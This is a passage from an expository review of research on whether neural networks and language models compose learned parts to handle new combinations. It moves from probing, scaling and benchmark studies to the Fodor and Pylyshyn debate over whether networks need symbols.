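Ordinary vision networks, which learn their own features, made the same kinds of mistake when the symbols were images. Their sums for new pairs were too small, but became more accurate with more varied training. They did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and the theorem need not apply to a network that changes its features during training. Still, the results show that clean, separate features do not guarantee correct behaviour on new combinations.

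### Features that can be read but don't add up

A probe can read a feature perfectly from a representation even when a classifier trained on some combinations fails on a new one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a blue circle is at (8, 6), a red circle at (4, 6) and a red square at (4, 2). A classifier that learns colour from these three objects should put the boundary halfway between blue and red, where the first number is 6. If the features are additive, a blue square is at (8, 2) and the classifier labels it correctly. If the blue square is at (5, 2) instead, the classifier labels it red. A probe trained on all four objects can move the boundary to 4.5 and read every colour correctly, but only because its training data includes the blue square.

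Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same difference in vision networks they trained from scratch. They varied the share of possible combinations (of colour and shape, for instance) that appeared in training, then tested the networks on the rest. They measured decodability by fitting linear probes on examples of every combination.

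| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of probes | Additive structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Features entangled | About chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | Starting to emerge | 60–80% |
| 75–100% | No further gain | $R^2$ above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

Features became readable well before they became additive, and accuracy on new combinations rose along with additivity. These accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each network's best training checkpoint by its score on the test combinations. More varied training could improve additivity and accuracy independently, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that one causes the other.

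The same paper proves that if the features are exactly additive and their vectors are independent enough, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right about all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80. When Uselis and colleagues tested this with large pretrained vision models, the best ones exceeded 90 percent accuracy on some features, such as colour and background, but no model was close to perfect on every feature.

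In the 2026 paper that measured additive fits in image networks, Uselis and colleagues also proved that generalizing to new combinations can require an additive representation. Suppose a linear classifier learns from any of several permitted sets of combinations, and must always get every other combination right and assign the same probabilities whichever set it learned from. For features with two values and standard training, this is possible only if the representation is additive and different features have perpendicular directions. Requiring identical probabilities is strict, and they call it an idealization. Real models fell short of this ideal, but across families of pretrained vision models, those with a better additive fit were also more accurate on new combinations when the probes had learned from a tenth of all combinations.

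As the random copies of BERT showed, a probe can read features even from a network with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depend on two hidden numbers. Once a random network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. They also measured the reverse, how much of the network's activity the two numbers explain. This was about 20 percent for the random network, 78 percent for a trained network of the same size, and 99 percent for one trained with a penalty on large weights. However, very wide random networks did nearly as well as trained ones on inputs unlike those in training, so handling such inputs doesn't always require a representation dominated by the relevant features.

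### More data, or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of training images hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 percent on new combinations. But in that experiment, for example, each colour appeared with only one shape. A network could therefore identify the colour from the shape alone, and more images of the same combinations could not correct that mistake.

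*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026), a study of image generators, used less extreme training data, with four shapes, eight colours and 5,000 to 15,000 images. It likewise found that covering more combinations helped more than adding images of combinations already included.

Scaling does work when it adds new combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built families of artificial tasks from $M$ modules. Each module is a grid of weights, and each task sums at most $K$ of these grids to form a small network. They trained an ordinary network to imitate these small networks, given an input and a description of the task, and held out some tasks for testing.

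Networks did better on the held-out tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and the number they needed grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, although they had more room to memorize. Redhardt and colleagues proved that an ordinary network can come within an error of $\varepsilon$ on every task in such a family with a number of units on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

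There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three out of 32. Doubling the number of modules therefore multiplies what a memorizing network must store by almost nine, while the part of this bound that depends on $M$ only doubles. With enough modules, a network that composes needs to store much less than one that memorizes.

The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it. Christensen and colleagues' toy model is a reason for caution, because it predicted almost perfectly but had little to recombine where they looked. In the scaling experiments, training found solutions that worked on new tasks, but only if the training tasks covered the modules well. If the modules split into two halves that never occur together in training, different task families can fit the training data equally well but imply different answers for tasks that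 mix the halves. Modules that rarely appeared in training also caused failures, but having a few very common modules did no harm.

The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the $R^2$ on held-out tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for six kinds of description, including one that consisted only of worked examples. In that case a linear decoder could identify the modules from the network's hidden activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.90, but not from the input. Some networks that received the list of modules directly still failed on new tasks, and that information faded in their deeper layers.

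Across all these networks, decodability correlated with success on new tasks. Redhardt and colleagues scored their decoders on held-out tasks, while the vision study fitted its probes on every combination, so this correlation need not contradict the finding that features can be decodable without being additive. A decoder that works on combinations it wasn't trained on is much stronger evidence of reusable parts.

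Researchers can also build separate modules into a network and compare it with an undivided one. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), the modular networks did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The tasks were themselves modular, and a special learning rule aligned the modules with them, so the results show only that modules help when they match the task's structure.

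A network may also contain a useful part without using it. Kumon and Yanaka, whose search found a subnetwork that translated new sentence structures better than the whole network, also tested a harder structure. In training, phrases such as "in the room" never modified the subject of a sentence, but in the test they did. The whole network translated none of these sentences correctly, while a subnetwork translated 57 percent. As before, the search used examples of the new structure to find the subnetwork. The network's own training included no such examples, so it could not have learned which weights to ignore.

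### From SCAN and COGS to pretrained models

For several years, researchers mostly studied new combinations using artificial languages. The best known was SCAN (2018), which has commands such as "jump twice". COGS (2020) has networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its test sentences put words and phrases in grammatical roles they didn't have in training. Networks trained from scratch often did badly on both.

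*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of tests like these, in which making pretrained models larger did not improve their results after fine-tuning and sometimes worsened them. Larger models did improve when given examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. The training method may be part of the problem. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, found that models fine-tuned to imitate correct outputs overfit the combinations that were common in training. Rewarding models for correct final answers instead gave better results on new combinations.

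These tests are poorly suited to today's language models. A pretrained model has probably already seen many of the supposedly new combinations, a problem that *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls combination leakage. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) adds that the inputs in SCAN and COGS spell out the solution, so a network only has to carry it out.

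### Adjectives and nouns in twelve models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested adjective-noun phrases in March 2026 by comparing what probes could read inside a model with how the same model answered. They used a basic version, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version from each of four language model families (LLaMA 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2).

In the first task, models judged whether a sentence still follows when an adjective is dropped, as "The runner set a record" follows from "The runner set a new record". In the second, they judged whether a red car is a red vehicle and whether a small elephant is a small animal. The third tested whether they know that a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat isn't. The table gives the scores for two of the families. The first two tasks are scored by F1, which combines the accuracy for each kind of answer, and the third by plain accuracy.

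| Model | Dropped adjective | Red car, small elephant | Trenchcoat, turncoat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 78.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, tuned | 18.0 | 33.7 | 72.6 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.5 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 29.6 | 33.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8 | 36.8 | 45.2 |

Scores varied widely and sometimes fell when models were larger or tuned, but the internal measurements were much steadier. For the first two tasks, linear probes identified the right answer better than a random baseline at every layer tested, and usually did best in the middle layers. For the coats, comparing the similarity of word vectors also beat the baseline. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it. The compositionality gap is a similar failure to use information a model already has.

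The behavioural scores are hard to interpret, though. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the second task, the score a model gets by giving the same answer every time when half the right answers are "yes". Three scored exactly 78.49 on the first task, which also suggests a constant answer. A lower score may therefore come from a model that has started to distinguish the cases but often gets them wrong, rather than from one that has lost an ability.

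The internal evidence comes only from probes and similarity scores, so it doesn't show that the models use the information. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and all were well behind the best models when the study appeared. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) sets out rules for combining behavioural tests, probes and interventions. It applies them to a small model on pairs like "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", including a construction absent from the model's training.

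### Carrying water in a swimming cap

Some researchers infer recombination from behaviour alone. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), asked 100 people and two OpenAI models to replace a missing tool in 20 invented situations. To carry water without a glass, for instance, they could choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or an irrelevant object. The plate and fork are associated with glasses, but only the swimming cap would hold water well, so a model that relied on association would choose wrongly.

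People were right 85.8 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7 percent across all settings, and GPT-4o averaged 74.5 percent. When GPT-4o first wrote out an evaluation of each object, it reached 85.0 percent, about the same as people. Written reasoning also raised GPT-3.5's score by about 9 points.

GPT-3.5 chose the swimming cap 10 percent of the time, while GPT-4o chose it every time. The written answers suggest why GPT-3.5 did worse, since its answers mentioned that the cap keeps water out but rarely concluded that it could also keep water in. Gjerde and colleagues argue that GPT-4o broke objects into properties, such as being waterproof, and recombined those properties for a new purpose.

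This is plausible, but the experiment can't show that it happened inside the model. A model's written explanation may not match the computation behind its answer, and the model may have seen similar answers in training, since the internet contains plenty of advice on improvised tools. Among people, only 23 percent said they had reasoned about properties, while 65 percent said they had pictured the situation. If people can answer these questions correctly without consciously listing properties, a model's high score is weak evidence that it works through properties.

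### New combinations in 2026

Models handle new combinations much better when they write out intermediate steps. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models learned operations such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. One operation appeared in training only by itself. Models that wrote down each step still used it with high accuracy in chains of nine operations, while models that answered directly did poorly. As with two-step questions, success with written steps is weaker evidence of what the network can combine internally.

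Fine-tuning data can also matter. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that adding equivalent compositions to the data made Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B significantly better at predicting the output of programs.

Combining parts that interact remains difficult, at least for small networks. Qi and colleagues trained transformers with up to 88 million parameters to turn one grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns or rotating small blocks. The largest solved 79.6 percent of ordinary new puzzles, but only 55.3 percent of puzzles whose moves partly cancel or hide each other, and 15.8 percent of the longest of these. The gap remained even when solutions were no longer than those in training. Performance returned to about the ordinary level when the researchers limited the interactions between moves, and also when they supplied every move but the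 last, so finding the moves was hard as well as combining them.

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of leaked combinations by showing models every example and asking for a program that captures the rule. Each input was a string of four letters, and each letter controlled four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. A program that treats the letters separately scores 100, while one that lists all 16 examples scores 0. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 27.3 when it controlled a column, and 0.7 when it controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells were almost always correct but were essentially lookup tables. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote compact programs that got nearly every example wrong.

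On more practical tasks, errors grow with the number of components. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026), models had to complete web pages assembled from familiar components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85 to 19 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 97 to 46 percent. Some decline is inevitable because each added component is another chance to make a mistake. But if each component failed independently at the rate implied by the three-component pages, the models would still have completed about 65 and 92 percent of the eight-component pages, so most of the decline seems to come from having many components on the page at once.

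The language models in these studies are small or date from early 2025 or before, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score much higher. GPT-6 Astra's success on questions with several hidden steps also suggests this. But a higher score on eight-part pages wouldn't show that those models combine parts better, because they could also improve by making fewer mistakes on each part. Comparing the score with what independent errors would predict would help distinguish these two explanations.

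## Do these findings show that networks can do without symbols?

The findings show that networks can do without built-in symbols on the tasks researchers have tested. But training may produce symbols, so the findings don't show that trained networks contain none. The dispute that Fodor and Pylyshyn began in 1988 is mostly about this possibility, since their argument concerns what a working mind contains, whether built in or learned.

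### The dilemma, premise by premise

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.
3. Anything with such parts and such processes is a symbol system.
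4. If a network lacks them, it doesn't explain why thought is systematic.
5. If a network has them, it is one way of building a symbol system, not an alternative to one.

Connectionism is the theory that the mind works like a neural network. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the dilemma that connectionism is either an inadequate theory of the mind's design or not a rival to the symbolic theory.

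Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise is that nothing in a network's design requires it to be systematic, though they accept that it *could* be. A network could just as well draw conclusions from premises with one, three or five clauses joined by "and", but not from premises with two, four or six. Minds with such gaps don't seem to exist, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

If networks develop this structure because reusable parts help them predict all kinds of sentences, then the structure extends only as far as their training does. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word vectors, in which king − man + woman may land near "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would be arbitrary, and nothing in the model's design would place it near that result.

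For the fifth premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the VAX, a computer of the time. Its circuits are also a network of simple elements that pass signals to one another, yet it stores and manipulates symbols like any other computer. We can learn from a description of the circuits how the machine is built, but not which program it runs.

Early critics disputed the assumption that networks lack structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to give networks such representations, and concluded that structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. This weakens the charge that networks must lack systematicity, but invites the other charge, that they merely implement symbols. There were quite a few candidate networks by the time *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally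 unclear whether any of them explained systematicity without implementing a symbol system, a question that now arises for language models too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a symbol system is also broader than people might expect. It doesn't require a single processor that does one thing at a time, or stored rules, since a machine's program can be wired into it. They also call the definition neutral on whether knowledge is innate, so a network that learned all its symbols from data would still count as a symbol system.

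### From separate subnetworks to "obviating the need"

Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks may be able to learn compositionality, "obviating the need for specialized symbolic mechanisms". They are arguing against the view that engineers should combine neural networks with explicit symbolic components. Some steps in their argument from the masks to this conclusion are stronger than others.

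The masks show that many of the trained networks had separate parts for separate subtasks. It is reasonable to infer that the networks compose these parts, since a network that solves the whole puzzle must combine its "inside" and "touching" detectors somehow. But joining two yes-or-no answers with "and" takes only a unit that becomes active when both detectors do, and Fodor and Pylyshyn never doubted that networks could do that.

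Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with whether a network that understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Suppose a network has unrelated features for "John as lover" and "John as loved". Each feature could have its own removable subnetwork, so the network could pass a test for separate parts and still understand the first sentence without understanding the second. Structural compositionality is therefore compatible with a complete lack of systematicity.

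The findings show that symbols don't need to be built in for the rules that Lepori and colleagues tested. Their closing discussion is more modest than the abstract, and suggests only that networks might learn "some simple pseudo-symbolic computations" from data. Later work makes it more plausible that networks can do without built-in symbols more broadly. Wu, Geiger and Millière's transformer learned from scratch to follow chains of variables, which requires keeping track of which value belongs to which variable.

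Learning this way takes a lot of data, though. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that large language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears about 10 to 100 million. Models trained on as few words as a child hears are much less impressive. Even if networks can learn without built-in structure, they might still need it to learn as efficiently as people do.

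These findings do not show that the trained networks contain no symbols. Calling a learned computation "pseudo-symbolic" leaves open what it would need to be truly symbolic.

### Six marks of a language of thought

Listing what symbols would involve can make the question more precise. The *language of thought* hypothesis holds that minds represent things in a format resembling a formal language. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum point out in *The Best Game in Town* that such a format needs more than compositionality, which maps arguably have too, since a map's content depends on its markers and their arrangement. They propose six further marks of such a format. They defend the hypothesis for people and animals, so the last column of the table applies their list to the networks discussed so far.

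| Mark | What it requires | Evidence in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Removing one part leaves the others intact | Partial: many ablations and edits are specific, but parts often overlap |
| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same item whether he loves or is loved | Good for GPT-OSS on code, logic and grammar, weaker on arithmetic |
| Predicate-argument structure | Applying a predicate to an argument gives something true or false | Partial: GPT-OSS distinguishes subjects from objects, but the full stop mainly stores a list of words |
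| Logical operators | A separate "not", "and", "or" or "if" that works on any proposition | Almost none: models solve syllogisms, but these studies isolated no operator |
| Inferential promiscuity | Many kinds of inference can use a representation automatically, without natural language | Mixed: Claude can use "France" to recall a capital or a currency, but models often find a middle step and fail to use it |
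| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for "bottle" without any particular shape or colour | Good: one "digit product" edit works across programming languages |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many, perhaps all, of these marks aren't strictly necessary for a symbol system. They expect the marks to occur together, so finding some should raise our confidence that the rest are present. By that standard, the best language models look somewhat like symbol systems. The biggest gap is logical operators, which Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call a hallmark of such systems. Researchers could look for one by taking a vector for "not" from sentences about, say, the weather and adding it to a model's states for sentences about geography.

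Role-filler independence is the most disputed property in the table. McCoy and colleagues' evidence for it relies on tensor products. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that tensor products don't qualify, because binding a word to a role this way doesn't preserve the original word. We can calculate "cats" from the grid of numbers for "cats chase dogs", but no part of the grid is "cats" itself.

A footnote in Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper shows what is at stake. They require the physical state for a complex expression to satisfy

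$$F[P\,\&\,Q] = B(F[P],\,F[Q])$$

where $F$ gives the state for each expression and $B$ is a physical relation that is the same for all of them. This is almost identical to the condition that Andreas uses for compositional representations in networks. The difference is that $B$ relates two states that are both present in the machine, while a network's rule may merge two vectors into a third.

The reason for the requirement matters more than its wording here. Fodor and Pylyshyn want the parts to be present because the structure of a symbol has to *cause* what the system does. Edits test this directly, and those to GPT-OSS's states usually had the intended effect. So the tensor-product results seem to meet the purpose of the classical definition, though not its letter. (Transformers also come closer to the letter than a single vector suggests, because they keep a separate vector for every word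 in the text.)

### Symbols in the limit, or fuzzy binding

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think that networks make symbols unnecessary, so symbolic theories are at best rough descriptions. Implementationalists agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one. McCoy and colleagues prefer *limitivism*, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice realize them only approximately. They trace this view to Smolensky's 1988 work and leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, less noise or something else.

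Their main evidence is that their formula and edits work very well but not perfectly. However, the imperfect fit may also come from flaws in the formula. In some models, changing only the fitting method greatly improved the formula's predictions for unfamiliar pairings, so some of the remaining error may come from the measurement rather than the networks.

Smolensky's *continuity principle* makes limitivism more specific. Under this principle, minds encode and process information in continuously varying numbers, even when the information has a compositional structure. A role could then hold a blend, such as 70 percent "cats" and 30 percent "dogs", which has no counterpart in a conventional symbol system. McCoy and colleagues used only whole fillers and whole roles, so their experiments didn't test for blends.

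Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to the idea that a word's meaning could be merely similar from one use to the next. In their example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings were only similar, we would need to know which kind of similarity keeps the inference valid. Both relations being transitive isn't enough, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and learning that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris wouldn't help show that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

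A defender of approximate composition can accept that the inference is not guaranteed. If the meaning of "slower than" shifts only slightly between uses, the conclusion about turtles and Ferraris is safe. A conclusion about two animals of nearly equal speed might not be, and small shifts could add up over a long chain of inferences. This account answers the charge of vagueness by predicting where reasoning should fail.

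How much meanings shift with context is an empirical question. In a passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, Smolensky expected that subtracting "can without coffee" from "can with coffee" would give quite a different result from doing the same with "tree". Christensen and colleagues tested nearly the same thing by editing coding models. Function edits worked well across programming languages, so functions behaved more like the context-independent parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded than like coffee in Smolensky's example. Loops and recursion were more like coffee, because their contribution changed with the language.

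Raphaël Millière argued in a talk at the Australian National University that the dilemma is a false choice. On his account, transformers compute over structured representations, so they avoid the charge of lacking systematicity. But they don't merely implement a classical system, because they bind variables in a fuzzy way, through attention. A conventional program fetches a variable's value from one address, whereas an attention head takes a weighted average, with perhaps 95 percent from the right line of a program and 5 percent from the others.

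Fuzzy binding does work differently from symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could point to the VAX again. The voltages in its circuits also vary continuously, but this doesn't affect the program because the circuits treat every voltage in a certain range as a 1. Fuzzy binding is an alternative to symbols only if the fuzziness affects what the network can do.

### Noisy symbols or no symbols?

Researchers could test whether a network relies on symbols by replacing its internal states with perfectly symbolic versions and measuring which abilities get worse. If the network implements symbols with noise, removing the noise should do no harm and might improve performance. But if it composes without symbols, the deviations from the symbolic versions should carry information that it uses, so removing them should make it worse at some tasks.

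McCoy and colleagues have run part of this test, and their results so far suggest that the deviations from the formula are noise. GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's states as with its own, and newly trained decoders did better with the formula's states. But the tasks followed strict rules, so even useful deviations would have helped little. A fairer test would include less regular judgments, such as how plausible an event is or what "dog spoon" most likely means.

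Another approach is to look at the states between two symbols. A conventional symbol is either present or absent, so a gradual change from one to another should produce a sudden switch in behaviour. A system that uses blends should behave sensibly at the intermediate states too. Gemma-4-31B switched abruptly between functions and produced many invalid programs near the switch, which looks more like discrete symbols. But programs are a poor place to look for blends, because there is no obvious compromise between adding digits and multiplying them. Sentences like "Jerry and Paul collided" might be better, because each man is partly the one who acts and partly the one acted on.

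The pattern of a model's mistakes is weaker evidence against symbols than it seems. With long lists, language models often confuse an item with its neighbours, which would be expected if they represent position on a continuous scale. But a conventional computer, which does use symbols, could make the same mistakes if its memory addresses were slightly unreliable. If no experiment distinguished a continuous scale from unreliable addresses, the remaining disagreement would be about what "symbol" means.

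### At which level are symbols needed?

Griffiths and colleagues try to settle part of the dispute by using two of the three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. The *computational level* describes the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The *algorithmic level* describes the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. For a model that completes sentences, a grammar might correctly describe the problem whether or not anything inside the model resembles one.

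One view is that symbols are still needed at the computational level. The networks that behave most systematically were trained on language, computer code and mathematics, all of which are symbolic systems. People supplied the symbols in the training data, so in this sense nobody has yet shown that a network can do entirely without them.

At the algorithmic level, Griffiths and colleagues make a more limited claim than their paper's title might suggest. They argue that the ability to combine ideas, produce novel sentences and learn quickly is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind, unless networks have symbols as well. Researchers relied on this evidence for decades, but networks now do much of the same. In one study, about 67 percent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that occurred nowhere in its training data.

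That exception is more important now because the 2026 experiments offer evidence of symbolic structure in the networks' own representations. McCoy is an author of both papers, and they are compatible because Griffiths and colleagues explicitly allow that networks might produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. If networks do implement such systems, their success no longer counts against symbolic theories of the mind. Russin and colleagues make a related point about people: a compositional description of a language explains what its speakers do only if the speakers actually use a compositional system.

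### Pattern matching and human lapses

Sceptics doubt that the behaviour is even systematic. Millière and Buckner describe the dispute over a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a transformer to work out the rules of a long series of small invented languages, each from a few examples. The network became as accurate as people on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than appeared in training, and that its performance depended on which invented word stood for which meaning. They concluded that it had learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

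People aren't perfectly systematic either. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although it obeys the rules of English. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute such failures to limited memory rather than missing knowledge. People often do better with more time or pencil and paper, and they easily follow a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

If that defence works for people, it should apply to networks too. Language models answer far more multi-step questions correctly when they can write out their reasoning, as people do with pencil and paper. So their failures when they can't do this are weak evidence that they can't compose.

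Some human errors are unrelated to memory. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world biases them toward the wrong answer. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained like Lake and Baroni's capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Perfect systematicity is therefore the wrong standard for a theory of the human mind, because a model that never made errors would match people less closely. But people who rely on a model's answers have no reason to relax that standard, since an error does just as much harm when it resembles a human one.

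Researchers disagree about how large the human lapses are. *Systematicity*, which combines psychological data with simulations, reports strong evidence that people generalize based purely on structure. Two common types of network didn't generalize as well as people did, but networks built around tensors overcame the problem. The first premise of the dilemma requires only that ordinary speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and no one has reported an exception.

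Failures that more memory wouldn't fix are the strongest evidence against composition. A rule that operates on symbols should work equally well whichever invented word stands for "jump", however much memory is available. Critics found that Lake and Baroni's network is sensitive to such labels, which is therefore better evidence of pattern matching than its trouble with extra repetitions. But the finding comes from a small network trained on artificial languages, so we can infer little from it about the largest language models.
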